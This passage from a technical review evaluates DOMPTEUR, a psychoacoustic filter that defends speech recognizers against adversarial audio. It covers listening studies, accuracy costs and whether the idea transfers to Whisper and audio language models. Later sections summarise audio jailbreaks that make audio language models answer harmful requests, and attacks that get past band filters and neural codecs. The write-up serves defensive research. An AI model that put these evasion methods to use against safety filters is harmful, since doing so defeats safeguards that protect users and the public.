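All the attacks in the main experiment used a single target sentence and one trained recognizer per margin. A target sentence that sounds more like the original recording might need fewer changes, and another training run might produce a recognizer that is easier or harder to attack. A margin of 12 dB stopped a reasonable attack in most cases, but a defender needs to know the smallest amount of noise with which an attack can succeed, and the experiment doesn't establish that.

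The team has published its code and trained models, so outside researchers could test this, but no independent group appears to have published a rerun of the attack or a stronger one. The closest follow-up, from the same university, is *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021). In it, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer removed fast-changing features from the input of similar hybrid recognizers, using a low-pass filter, a method that extracts slowly changing features, or both. They report that their final model was more than four times as robust to targeted attacks as the unmodified one. This isn't an independent check of the earlier results, because the study tests a different filter and Kolossa also helped develop DOMPTEUR.

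Independent tests have overturned this kind of result before. The speech defense that compares the transcription of a whole recording with transcriptions of its parts had also held up against its developers' adaptive attacks. But its protection depended on where it cut the recording. Hussain and colleagues recount that other researchers then designed an attack that accounted for several possible cuts at once. It fooled the detector every time, with very little added noise.

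## What did listeners hear?

Decibel measurements can't show what people notice, so Eisenhofer and colleagues also asked 355 listeners to rate the attacks. The listeners rated each attack alongside the original recording, which a real victim would not have.

### Six versions of the same recording

The study used MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), a standard test of sound quality. Participants compare several versions of a recording with the original, called the reference, and rate each from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). The unlabelled versions include the original itself and a deliberately bad version, called the anchor. A careful listener should rate the hidden original highest and the anchor lowest, so the ratings also reveal who is guessing.

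Each set had six versions: the hidden original, the anchor, an attack on plain Kaldi with psychoacoustic hiding, and three filter-aware attacks with margins (Φ) of 0, 6 and 12 dB. To make the anchor, the team mixed the noise from three of the attacks in equal parts and added it to the original. They made this noise strong enough that the anchor's SNRseg was at least 6 dB lower than that of any attack in the set, which means roughly four times as much noise energy.

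The participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, rated two sets each of speech, music and birdsong. They were 42 years old on average and used their own headphones or loudspeakers. The team excluded anyone who could not tell the anchor from the original. The analysis covers 12,780 ratings, exactly 36 for each of the 355 people, so all 355 evidently passed this check. The paper does not give the number who failed.

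### What the ratings can show

The main analysis compares how much ratings differ between versions with how much they differ within each version. The result was F(5, 12780) = 8335.6 with η² = .765, meaning that the version accounted for 76.5% of the variation in ratings. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that their system forces perturbations into the audible range.

This result alone can't support that conclusion, because the six versions include the original and the anchor. If listeners had given the original 95 points, all four attacks 40 and the anchor 5, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each version, η² would be .76. That is almost the same as the reported value, even though the attacks on the filtered system would have sounded no worse than the attack on plain Kaldi.

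The analysis also treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave 36 of them and a generous listener tends to rate generously throughout. This probably matters little because the effect is so large. The team also ran regressions that adjusted the error estimates for groups of related ratings, and the differences between versions remained clear.

Those regressions reveal more about the attacks. They appear to rank the versions from 1 (the original) to 6 (the anchor), with the attacks ordered by expected noise, and to measure how closely the ratings follow that ranking. The coefficients, which are practically correlations, were −.905 for speech, −.871 for music and −.830 for birdsong.

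If all four attacks had received the same rating, the correlation could not have been this strong for speech or music. The strongest possible correlation would arise if listeners agreed perfectly and placed the attacks halfway between the original and the anchor, with ratings of 100, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 0. The correlation with the numbers 1 to 6 would then be

$$r = \frac{-250}{\sqrt{17.5 \cdot 5000}} = -0.845$$

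Any disagreement between listeners would weaken it. So if the numbering is as it appears, listeners must have rated some attacks on speech and music lower than others. The value for birdsong is just within the limit, but if the attacks had all sounded alike, listeners would have had to agree almost perfectly to produce it.

The coefficients do not show which attacks differed. If the three filter-aware attacks had sounded equally bad and only the hiding attack had sounded better, the correlation could still have reached −0.94. It could have reached −0.99 if the hiding attack on plain Kaldi had sounded just like the attack at Φ = 0, which would mean that a filter with no margin made attacks no easier to hear.

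Eisenhofer and colleagues claim that listeners can easily tell attacks on the filtered system from attacks on plain Kaldi. The claim depends on a chart of the ratings for each version, which covers only loudspeaker users. They report no tests comparing the attacks in pairs, which would settle the question. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings for speech and birdsong, which is surprising because headphones usually make faint noise easier to hear. But the listening device explained at most 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

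The study had many listeners but tested very few sounds. Only two speech attacks had succeeded at Φ = 12 in the main experiment, so the two speech sets presumably used those two. In both attacks, the noise was far stronger than the speech, and the anchors were even noisier. Listeners may rate a moderately noisy attack higher when they compare it with such a noisy anchor.

When the team had a choice of recordings, it picked those with the least noise at Φ = 12, as an attacker facing that margin would. But an attacker facing a margin of 0 or 6 dB would pick the recordings that need the least noise at that margin, which may be different. The study may therefore overstate how easy it is to hear a well-chosen attack at small margins. It also left out Φ = 9, the largest margin at which an attack had succeeded with less noise than speech.

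### Listeners could also hear the hidden attacks

Schönherr and colleagues had used the same type of test in 2018 for their original hiding attack. Thirty people, listening through headphones in a soundproofed chamber, rated nine sets of speech, music and birdsong. Each set had three attacks, which could exceed the masking threshold by 0, 20 or 40 dB, and an anchor, which was an attack made without any hiding. The team excluded three people who misjudged the original audio or the anchor too often, leaving 27.

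The listeners almost always gave the original 100 points and usually rated the hidden attacks lower. In one birdsong set, the hidden attacks often received more than 80 points, about as many as the original. The attack without hiding scored lowest in every set, so hiding helped but rarely made an attack impossible to tell from the original. The strictest setting scored slightly better than the other two, though only its advantage over the 40 dB setting was statistically significant.

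Listeners could already hear attacks on an undefended recognizer when they compared the audio side by side with the original. The filter can make the attacks more audible, but this matters in practice only if it changes how someone without the original reacts. Schönherr and colleagues acknowledged that a victim would not normally know the original. The scores from 2018 and 2021 are not comparable, because the later study used a much noisier anchor.

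MUSHRA is not well suited to faint differences. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, point out that engineers mainly use it for intermediate sound quality and have other tests for small impairments. MUSHRA therefore suits the loud attacks at Φ = 12 better than the hidden attacks they are compared with.

### Judging one clip at a time

In the single-clip test by Qin and colleagues, people reported noise in the hidden attacks only slightly more often than in the originals. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) got a very different result in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. They attacked an end-to-end recognizer and asked 25 colleagues and friends to take a browser-based survey. The participants heard ten clips one at a time and decided whether each was clean or had unusual noise, artifacts or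 manipulations. They later compared altered clips with the originals.

| Version | Mean signal-to-noise ratio | Rated clean when heard alone | Rated identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 82% | 90% |
| Attack using the masking threshold | 7.06 dB | 36% | 44% |
| Attack limiting only the perturbation's size | 22.74 dB | 14% | 0% |
| Masking attack made to survive room echo | 3.60 dB | 6% | 0% |
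| Size-limited attack made to survive room echo | 15.64 dB | 2% | not tested |

(The signal-to-noise ratios are averages over all the attacks the team computed, not only those in the survey.)

Even without the original for comparison, participants flagged 64% of the attacks that used the masking threshold, compared with 18% of the originals. This may differ from the earlier result partly because Ettenhofer and colleagues, unlike Qin and colleagues, also modelled noise-like maskers, so their attack could add more sound before reaching the model's threshold for audibility. The wording of the question may also have mattered, since people asked about manipulations are likely to listen for them.

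The survey was small, and each percentage in the column for clips heard alone is based on only 50 answers. The audio player also showed the waveform, so some participants may have seen a difference they did not hear.

The loudness of the original recording can affect what listeners hear even more than the type of attack does. Vadillo and Santana computed perturbations that each made a classifier mislabel many one-second recordings of the same command, such as "yes" or "stop". Eighteen people heard single clips and rated how natural they sounded, from 1 for a clearly artificial disturbance to 5 for none. Among quiet recordings, 86.9% of the altered clips scored 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the unaltered ones. Among loud recordings, the altered clips scored 4 or 5 more often than the unaltered ones.

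The same people then took an ABX test. They heard an original and an altered clip, labelled A and B in random order, followed by a third clip, X, which was one of the two. They had to say whether X was A or B, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right in 35 of 36 trials for quiet recordings and 33 of 36 for medium ones. For loud recordings they were right in 20 of 36, which is not significantly better than guessing.

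The same type of perturbation can thus be obvious in one recording and inaudible in another, even in a direct comparison. An attacker who can choose the recording will prefer a loud one without quiet stretches. Drawing general conclusions from the six sets in the 2021 study is therefore risky.

### Can a number replace listeners?

Vadillo and Santana ran their experiment mainly to test the measurements that researchers use instead of listeners. In many papers, a perturbation is acceptable if its peak level is at least 32 dB below the recording's. For every type of recording except silence, about 90% or more of their altered clips met this standard. Yet listeners could easily hear the perturbation in quiet and medium recordings.

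The usual measure, a single peak value for the entire recording, does not account for the pauses, where even a weak perturbation stands out. The researchers therefore measured average levels separately for the spoken part and the background. In about half of the recordings, the perturbation was less than 20 dB below the background sound. One clip on their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, has a perturbation 40 dB below the recording by the usual measure but only 19 dB below the background.

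Perturbations computed for a single recording were much weaker, and the researchers left them out because they considered them undoubtedly imperceptible. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to perturbations that have to work on many recordings. A later version of the study by the same two researchers (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) had 36 listeners and again found the usual measures unreliable. In a University of the Basque Country article, *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021), Vadillo said that different types of audio will probably need different measures.

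SNRseg, the measure used in *DOMPTEUR*, takes more account of pauses than a plain signal-to-noise ratio does, but both ignore masking. The survey by Ettenhofer and colleagues shows how misleading this can make the plain ratio. Their masking attack had on average 15.7 dB more noise than the attack that limited only the perturbation's size. Yet when participants ranked the four attacks by sound quality, they gave the masking attack an average rank of 1.18, where 1 is best, and the size-limited attack 2.58.

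Eisenhofer and colleagues write that their listening results correlate with SNRseg but give no coefficient. A correlation is plausible for the three filter-aware attacks, which the same program produced without hiding, but it is less certain when the hiding attack is included.

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest listening study, in which 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). The study compared the ratings with several automatic measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.18 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.35 for the best existing measure. When listeners instead chose which of two altered clips sounded more like the original,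 the correlation was 0.26 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.31 for an established psychoacoustic model of sound quality.

These low values partly reflect the choice of alterations. Liu and colleagues simulated several types of change instead of using the output of real attacks. They added noise, shifted the pitch by up to five semitones, and changed the speed by up to 20%. Even a very slight change of speed puts the waveform out of step with the original and drastically lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, although a listener may hardly notice it. Decibels are probably a better guide to what listeners hear when all the alterations are similar kinds of noise. The psychoacoustic model's weak result is still a reason for caution about a defense that relies on an older and simpler model of hearing.

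### Do people understand the command?

The 2021 study had listeners judge only sound quality, so it did not measure whether they could make out "send secret financial report" in the attacks. Schönherr and colleagues had tested this for their hiding attack by asking 22 people, none of them native English speakers, to write down what they heard in 21 clips. The word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacks, so the perturbation did not make the original sentence harder to understand.

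Listeners' error rate, measured against the hidden command, was far above 100%. The only words that matched were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which were also in the original sentences. The researchers also played some perturbations without the recording that normally covers them, and nobody recognized any speech.

Ettenhofer and colleagues found much the same. All their participants transcribed the original sentence correctly. The instructions also asked them to note any words in the background, and three people heard additional words. One of the three correctly identified "please" from the target "please open the door", in the attack that limited only the perturbation's size.

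Both teams attacked recognizers that had no filter. A perturbation that gets through a filter with a 12 dB margin is much louder and might sound more like speech, but no one has published a test of this.

Transcription may also be too demanding a test. A phone's owner who catches only "9-1-1" in a burst of noise can guess what the phone is about to do. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) therefore asked questions with two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. They generated new commands with a method by Carlini and colleagues, whose own garbled commands almost nobody had been able to transcribe. Each of the five experiments had 100 online participants, and on average 77% of them passed the checks on attention and audio.

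| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same task, with the two words shown only after the clip | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

All five results are clearly better than chance. In the last experiment, someone who heard only "minus" could have improved their odds by choosing the smaller number. But people were right 67.8% of the time even when the smaller number was wrong. Many of them must therefore have understood more than one word.

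The understanding was still partial. If participants either knew an answer or guessed, a score of 64.6% would mean they knew about 29% of the answers. The two experiments with missing words also used the 20 phrases that participants had best recognized as speech in an earlier experiment. In the published version, Lepori and Firestone (2022) concluded more cautiously that people "can sometimes" show such understanding.

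Unlike a real victim, the participants also knew to expect speech, because their instructions described English messages or sums that a robot had hidden in the clips. Without such a hint, most listeners in one test by Carlini and colleagues did not try to transcribe a garbled command. In both studies the command also played on its own, while an attack on DOMPTEUR mixes it with another recording.

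Researchers could also test the attacks on DOMPTEUR with two-choice questions, by playing people the successful examples at Φ = 12 and asking which of two sentences each one contains. If people did better than chance, the filter would have moved attacks some way towards its developers' further aim of having listeners hear the target sentence.

### A test without a warning

In all these experiments, listeners knew they were judging sound or listening for words. None of the experiments measured whether someone who expects nothing unusual would notice an attack.

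To test whether unsuspecting listeners notice an attack, researchers could recruit people for an unrelated task, such as answering questions about a short message. Each person would hear one clip once, without the original and without any mention of noise. One group would hear an unaltered recording, another a hiding attack on plain Kaldi, and two more a filter-aware attack, one at Φ = 0 and the other at Φ = 12. A fifth group would hear ordinary static as loud as the perturbation at Φ = 12, because people may put up with a bad recording without suspecting an attack.

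The order of the questions would matter. The researchers should first ask whether anything seemed unusual, then what might have caused it, and only after that ask about hidden words or whether the person would have stopped the device.

Such a study needs many people, because the first question puts participants on their guard and each can give only one unprepared answer. If 20% of people report something unusual in the unaltered recording, the study would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. That is about 1,450 people in total, four times as many as in 2021. The study would also need more than two successful speech attacks at Φ = 12, so that the result doesn't depend on a particular recording.

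Nearly everyone would probably hear the noise at that margin, because it was stronger than the speech in both known speech examples. It is much harder to predict how many would suspect an attack, or how many would notice anything at Φ = 0.

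## How much recognition accuracy does the filtering cost?

With a margin (Φ) of 12 dB, the filter makes attacks rare and noisy, but it also removes audible parts of ordinary speech. To measure the effect on accuracy, Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their recognizers on 333 unaltered sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, which contain 5,643 words and last about 42 minutes. They had trained each recognizer on about 81 hours of other recordings from the corpus. Plain Kaldi had a WER of 5.90%, or 333 errors, an average of one per sentence.

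### Accuracy at each margin

The last column compares each recognizer that uses both filters with one that uses only the band-pass filter.

| Margin Φ | WER without band-pass | WER with band-pass (200–7,000 Hz) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychoacoustic filter | 5.90% | 5.55% | |
| −3 dB | 6.06% | 5.83% | 5% |
| 0 dB | 6.50% | 6.10% | 10% |
| 3 dB | 6.68% | 6.13% | 10% |
| 6 dB | 6.72% | 6.45% | 16% |
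| 9 dB | 6.75% | 6.68% | 20% |
| 12 dB | 7.62% | 7.37% | 33% |
| 13 dB | 7.76% | 7.74% | 39% |
| 14 dB | 8.05% | 7.83% | 41% |

The error rate rises at every step in both WER columns, so the trend is very unlikely to be chance, even though any single figure could be off by a few tenths of a point.

Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 dB, which they report raises the error rate by 1.82 percentage points or more. An increase from 5.55% to 7.37% means 103 additional errors, roughly one for every three sentences. Compared with plain Kaldi, the increase is 1.47 points, or 25% more errors, because the band-pass filter offsets part of the loss. The 1.82-point figure is the better measure of the psychoacoustic filter's effect, since a developer could use the band-pass filter without it. Users whose device switched from plain Kaldi to the filtered system would notice the 1.47-point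 increase.

### The cheap settings give little protection

With both filters and no margin, the recognizer made only 11 more errors than plain Kaldi, but the filter-aware attack still succeeded on every recording. Raising the margin from 0 to 9 dB added 33 errors. Going from 9 to 12 dB added another 39 but cut successful attacks from 27 in 50 to two. Raising it to 14 dB added 26 more errors and stopped only the last two attacks. These results give some reason to choose 12 dB over 9, but much less to choose 14 over 12.

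Results with MP3 compression are similar. The recognizers that Andronic and colleagues trained and tested on MP3 speech got 18.8% of characters wrong at 128 kilobits per second, 18.6% at 64 and 20.2% at 24, compared with 17.8% for uncompressed speech. Each figure comes from a single trained model, but these results also suggest that removing some of the sound reduces accuracy only slightly, and that removing more reduces it further.

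Many defenses against adversarial examples reduce accuracy on ordinary input. *VanillaBench* (2026) measured this for image classifiers trained to resist attacks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, these classifiers got 50 to 84% of unaltered images right, compared with a reference accuracy of 93.58%. In speech recognition, *TransferBreaker* (2026), a defense against attacks computed on another model, had a WER of 18.9% on unaltered speech. That is 15% more errors than ordinary fine-tuning, which had a WER of 16.4%. An increase in errors of 25 to 33% is therefore not unusual for this field, although these percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because they protect against different attacks.

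### Does the band-pass filter really improve accuracy?

Band-pass filtering the audio to 200–7,000 Hz lowered the word error rate from 5.90% to 5.55%. Eisenhofer and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary recordings contain signals that aren't needed for recognition, and suggest that band-pass filters might improve speech recognition generally.

The improvement amounts to 20 fewer errors in 5,643 words. The team's grid search tested 36 settings, including no filter, with three models for each, on the same 333 sentences as the reported result. The best of 108 models will usually look better than it is, because its score is partly luck. Researchers normally avoid this by choosing models on separate development recordings, which this corpus has.

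Elsewhere in the grid, with no lower cut-off, upper cut-offs of 7,000, 6,000 and 5,000 Hz gave error rates of 5.72%, 5.95% and 5.71%. There is no obvious reason for accuracy to fall at 6,000 Hz and recover at 5,000 Hz, so differences of about 13 errors are probably due to chance.

Still, I would not dismiss the gain entirely.

The band-pass filter also lowered the WER at all eight margins in the table, by 0.25 points on average. Those recognizers came from separate training runs, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could still be specific to the test recordings. The twelve combinations with a lower cut-off of at most 200 Hz and an upper cut-off between 4,000 and 7,000 Hz had an average WER of 5.73%. If that is closer to the true figure for the chosen band, a 12 dB margin adds about 1.6 points to the WER, not 1.82.

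The grid also shows that Kaldi needs little of the frequency range to recognise these sentences. With a band from 200 to 3,000 Hz, which discards 65% of the range, the WER was 5.92%, one error more than plain Kaldi. Low frequencies mattered more than high ones. Raising the lower cut-off to 500 Hz gave a WER of 7.09%, the worst result in the grid and 20% more errors than plain Kaldi. Several vowels, such as those in "see" and "too", have their lowest resonance below 500 Hz.

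### Does Kaldi rely on sounds that people can't hear?

Eisenhofer and colleagues also gave three recognizers both ordinary recordings and recordings filtered with no margin.

| Recognizer | Ordinary speech | Filtered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Trained with the psychoacoustic filter | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Trained with both filters | 6.33% | 6.10% |

Plain Kaldi made 160 more errors on filtered speech, an increase of 48%. The team concludes that plain Kaldi relies heavily on inaudible parts of the signal, while the retrained recognizers have learned to ignore them.

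However, retraining removes most of the loss. The recognizer trained with only the psychoacoustic filter made 34 more errors on filtered speech than plain Kaldi made on ordinary speech. Retraining can't restore information that the filter has deleted, so missing information probably explains only about 34 of the 160 errors. The inaudible parts of speech seem to contain little useful information that a recognizer couldn't also get from the audible parts.

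The other 126 errors have two plausible explanations. Plain Kaldi may have learned to use faint components as cues, although louder ones would have worked as well. Or the gaps in the spectrogram may have disrupted it simply because its training data had none. Retraining would fix either problem, so the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

Research on compressed speech shows that spectral gaps alone can reduce recognition accuracy. In *Spectrally selective dithering for distorted speech recognition*, Borsky, Mizera and Pollak (2015) added noise to the frequency bands that MP3 compression had suppressed, which lowered the WER by up to 1.85 percentage points. The noise contained no information about the words, so it must have helped by making the input more like the speech the recognizer was trained on. They used an older type of recognizer and very low bitrates, so the size of the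 effect may not carry over to newer recognizers or higher bitrates.

The same trick would help settle the question for Kaldi. Researchers could fill the deleted bins with faint noise and run the plain recognizer again. A WER near 5.90% would mean the gaps had caused the extra errors, and one near 8.74% would suggest that Kaldi had been using the sound in those bins.

On ordinary speech, one retrained recognizer made 17 fewer errors than on filtered speech, and the other made 13 more. Both differences are small enough to be chance. But similar totals don't prove that the restored sound had no effect, because it could have corrected some words and caused errors in others. A word-by-word comparison of the transcripts would show whether this happened. The test also covers only Φ = 0, not the recommended margin.

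### Noise and other recording conditions

The test speech is among the easiest to recognize. Kaldi's standard procedure uses recordings from a microphone close to the speaker's mouth. According to NIST's *November 1992 ARPA Continuous Speech Recognition Benchmark Tests Corpora and Instructions* (1994), eight people read the 333 sentences of newspaper text, about 40 each. With so few speakers, one unusual voice can noticeably change the result.

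The same collection includes recordings that would make a harder test. According to NIST, a second microphone, whose type varied, also recorded every sentence, and journalists dictated some text spontaneously. Eisenhofer and colleagues report no results for these recordings or for noisy speech.

The filter could reduce recognition accuracy more when there is background noise. Noise raises the masking threshold, so the filter deletes speech sounds that it would have kept in a quiet room, and with a 12 dB margin it deletes still more. When Andronic and colleagues added white noise 10 dB below the speech, MP3 compression raised the share of wrong characters from 32.7 to 51.2%. With a babble of other voices at the same level, the share rose from 35.8 to 48.2%. These figures probably overstate the loss of accuracy, because the recognizer had been trained on uncompressed speech.

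Imitating the ear can also improve recognition in noise. *An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) tested a filter based on masking with a recognizer trained only on clean speech. Accuracy averaged about 85%, compared with 71% for standard features, across noise levels from 20 dB below the speech to equally loud. This filter had a different purpose and no margin like DOMPTEUR's, so the result doesn't show that deleting bins would help. It does mean that filtering could either raise or lower accuracy in noise.

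### High frequencies and higher voices

The band-pass filter may reduce recognition accuracy more for some speakers than for others. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* (Monson, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) reviews measurements of where speech sounds have their energy. In one study, the energy of "s" and "z" peaked at an average of 7,500 Hz for women and 6,200 Hz for men. An upper cut-off of 7,000 Hz therefore removes the average peak for women but keeps the one for men.

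Much of this loss doesn't show when the speech is plain text read aloud, because a recognizer that can't tell "sin" from "fin" by sound can often identify the word from the rest of the sentence. Kaldi uses a language model to do this. Context helps less with names and rare words. Monson and colleagues describe an experiment in which children who heard nothing above 4,000 Hz needed three times as many repetitions to learn made-up words as children who heard frequencies up to 9,000 Hz.

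High frequencies also seem to matter more in noise. In another experiment in the review, removing the band from 3,500 to 10,000 Hz hurt listeners' ability to identify consonants in noise more than removing any lower band did. In *Gender and vocal production mode discrimination using the high frequencies*, Monson, Lotto and Story (2014) found that listeners could recognize words from high frequencies alone after very few exposures, though the words came from "The Star-Spangled Banner", which many people know by heart.

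A band ending at 3,000 Hz barely reduced accuracy in the *Wall Street Journal* test, but it could work badly for children. *Transfer Learning from Adult to Children for Speech Recognition* (2018) cites research in which the resonances that distinguish vowels were over 60% higher in children than in adults, so a resonance at 2,500 Hz in an adult would be above 4,000 Hz in a child. Recognition also deteriorated faster for children's speech than for adults' when researchers reduced the upper limit from 4,000 to 1,500 Hz. The 7,000 Hz cut-off is high enough to leave room for children's higher resonances.

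The psychoacoustic filter may also damage consonants such as "s" and "f" more than vowels. The energy of these consonants is spread over many bins, so each bin has little, while the hearing model combines the energy in a whole critical band into one masker. A large margin could then delete most of the consonant. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't break down their errors by speech sound or speaker, so their results can't confirm this.

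### Computing and retraining

Eisenhofer and colleagues give no timings for the filters, but the overhead is probably small, since MP3 encoders have long calculated similar thresholds in real time on ordinary computers.

A developer has to choose the margin before training, and nobody has tested how well a recognizer trained with one margin works with another. The developer might therefore have to maintain two recognizers to offer a strict margin for door locks and a lenient one for dictation.

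Live speech may pose another problem. If the filter sets its decibel scale by the loudest bin in a recording, as the earlier attack by Schönherr and colleagues did, it can't set the scale until the speaker has finished. A voice assistant that transcribes live would have to estimate that level, and a wrong estimate would change how much speech the filter deletes.

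## Does the idea carry over to current speech models?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the masking-threshold filter on Whisper, audio language models or voice agents. The results in *DOMPTEUR* come from a hybrid recognizer that Eisenhofer and colleagues trained on about 81 hours of newspaper sentences, and many speech systems of 2026 work differently. OpenAI's Whisper is a single large network that turns audio into text. Audio language models, such as Qwen2-Audio, accept both sound and text and answer in words. Voice agents hold spoken conversations and may act for their users, for instance by changing a calendar.

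### Different features, training and targets

In DOMPTEUR, each time-frequency bin is a separate input to the network, so deleting a faint bin changes that input drastically. Whisper and Qwen2-Audio receive a log-mel spectrogram, which sums the energy within frequency bands that get wider towards high frequencies and then takes the logarithm. Deleting a masked bin hardly changes the sum if the same band also contains a much louder one. The filter would therefore have less effect close to loud components than in pauses and other places where a whole band is below the threshold.

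Some voice agents, such as Moshi, encode the waveform directly instead of computing a spectrogram. To use the filter with them, a developer would first have to turn the filtered spectrogram back into sound, which partly undoes the filtering.

Training is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, more than 8,000 times as much as Eisenhofer and colleagues used, and few organizations could repeat that training for several margins. Adapting an existing model to filtered speech would take much less computation, but that is also untested. It isn't known how many errors Whisper makes on filtered speech without adaptation. Plain Kaldi made 48% more errors, but Whisper's training data is far more varied, so Whisper may handle the gaps better.

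The attacker's goal can also be different. A targeted attack on a recognizer has to produce one particular sentence, whereas a jailbreak, which gets a model to give an answer that its safety training should prevent, can succeed with many different harmful answers. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) computed sounds that made the audio language model SALMONN-7B respond to harmful written requests it otherwise declined. Their stealthy versions worked on 7 to 40% of the requests, even though the model's Whisper component still transcribed the original recording correctly. Eisenhofer and colleagues also wanted listeners to hear the target sentence in an attack, but that aim makes little sense for a jailbreak that contains no sentence.

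The attacker may also be the user. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a model has no need to hide the sound, so making it audible doesn't stop them. Defenses against this have to consider what the person is asking for. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), for example, tested a guard model that blocks harmful spoken requests before they reach the main model.

### Removing frequencies from a jailbreak

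Gupta and colleagues also passed finished jailbreaks through a band-pass filter, one of several ways they degraded the sound. This is the closest thing to a test of speech-band filtering on an audio language model. The degradation often lowered the success rate, but many jailbreaks still worked, even though they were not designed to withstand the filter.

A band-pass filter that keeps only 200 to 7,000 Hz should remove all the noise from some of the attacks by Gupta and colleagues. They made the noise harder to hear by keeping it out of a wide band of frequencies. Since their recordings contained nothing above 8,000 Hz, three of their four settings confined the noise to frequencies below 100, 50 or 40 Hz. Attacks of this type succeeded 14% of the time on average, compared with 8% for random noise. However, an attacker who knew about the filter would use frequencies it doesn't remove.

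Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, measured how much a jailbreak depends on particular frequencies. They computed perturbations for 520 harmful spoken requests to Qwen2-Audio, and 76.7% of the requests succeeded. Removing the highest of eight frequency bands from the perturbations reduced the success rate to 5.4%, and removing the lowest reduced it to 24%. Removing only the range from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz, which is entirely above DOMPTEUR's upper cut-off, reduced it to 10%.

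These figures make filtering look better than it is. Chen and colleagues removed frequencies only from the perturbation, while a real filter would also remove them from the speech, and they warn against treating the result as a defense. They also computed new attacks for 20 requests, restricting the perturbation to certain bins. Attacks confined to one or two bands succeeded at most 40% of the time, but attacks using a random half of all bins succeeded 86% of the time on average. A band-pass filter that leaves 85% of the frequency range would probably not stop an attacker who knew about it. The masking-threshold filter is harder to judge, because it keeps the bins that stand out most from their surroundings, and a perturbation has to be stronger to change those bins much.

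Lossy compression, which also discards sounds people can't hear, has had limited success. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested MP3 and AAC compression against jailbreaks of audio language models. Both lowered the attacks' success rate, but it stayed above 20% for the stronger of two attackers. The paper suggests this is because these models can produce so many different outputs that even a weakened perturbation may lead to a harmful one.

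### Neural codecs as a bottleneck

A neural audio codec compresses sound with a trained network instead of an explicit model of hearing. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, called a latent vector. The codec replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a fixed table, the codebook. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, a third the error left after that, and so on. A decoder then rebuilds the sound from the chosen entries. A codec with few codebooks loses much of the detail in the speech, and perhaps the perturbation as well, while one with many preserves both.

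*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compared three neural audio codecs with MP3 and Opus, a format common in internet calls. The audio passed through a codec before the smaller "base" version of Whisper transcribed it, and nothing was retrained. The attacks were untargeted and limited only the perturbation's peak amplitude, to 0.001 or 0.005 of full scale. Without a codec, Whisper had a WER of 5.25% on unaltered audiobook recordings.

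| In front of Whisper | WER, attack ignores the codec (limit 0.001) | WER, attack accounts for the codec (limit 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.5% | 76.8% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% |

(With nothing in front of Whisper, there is no codec to account for, and both figures come from the same attack.)

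In the last three rows, which are the neural codecs, Whisper made fewer errors when the attacker knew about the codec and could add five times the amplitude. This is a warning sign, because such an attacker should do more damage. The two columns use different numbers of recordings, but that can hardly explain the difference. More likely, the attack was poor because it computed gradients as if the codec left the sound unchanged, the same shortcut that Carlini and Wagner used for MP3.

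Prescott and colleagues therefore built a better attack. When computing gradients, it replaces the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries that gives nearer ones more weight. It then gradually sharpens the weights until the average is close to the nearest entry. This attack caused far more errors when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed best against the attack that ignored the codec, but that advantage largely disappeared against the new one.

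The same problem may affect the evidence for DOMPTEUR, since the 2021 attack had no smooth approximation of the filter's mask. Prescott and colleagues' results show that such an approximation can change the conclusion about a defense, though not how much it would help an attack against this filter.

Their MP3 and Opus results also show that compression can increase errors when the recognizer isn't retrained. Under the weaker attack, wav2vec 2.0 did fairly well without compression, with a WER of 10.1%. Compression raised this to 17.5% with MP3 and 16.7% with Opus. But the bitrates were extremely low, at 8 and 4.5 kilobits per second, and a masking-threshold filter with a small margin would remove much less of the signal.

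### Adding noise instead of removing sound

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) presents a method called PALS. During training, PALS adds noise shaped by the masking threshold, so that the model learns to give the same answer with and without small disturbances. Unlike psychoacoustic filtering, it removes nothing from the sound.

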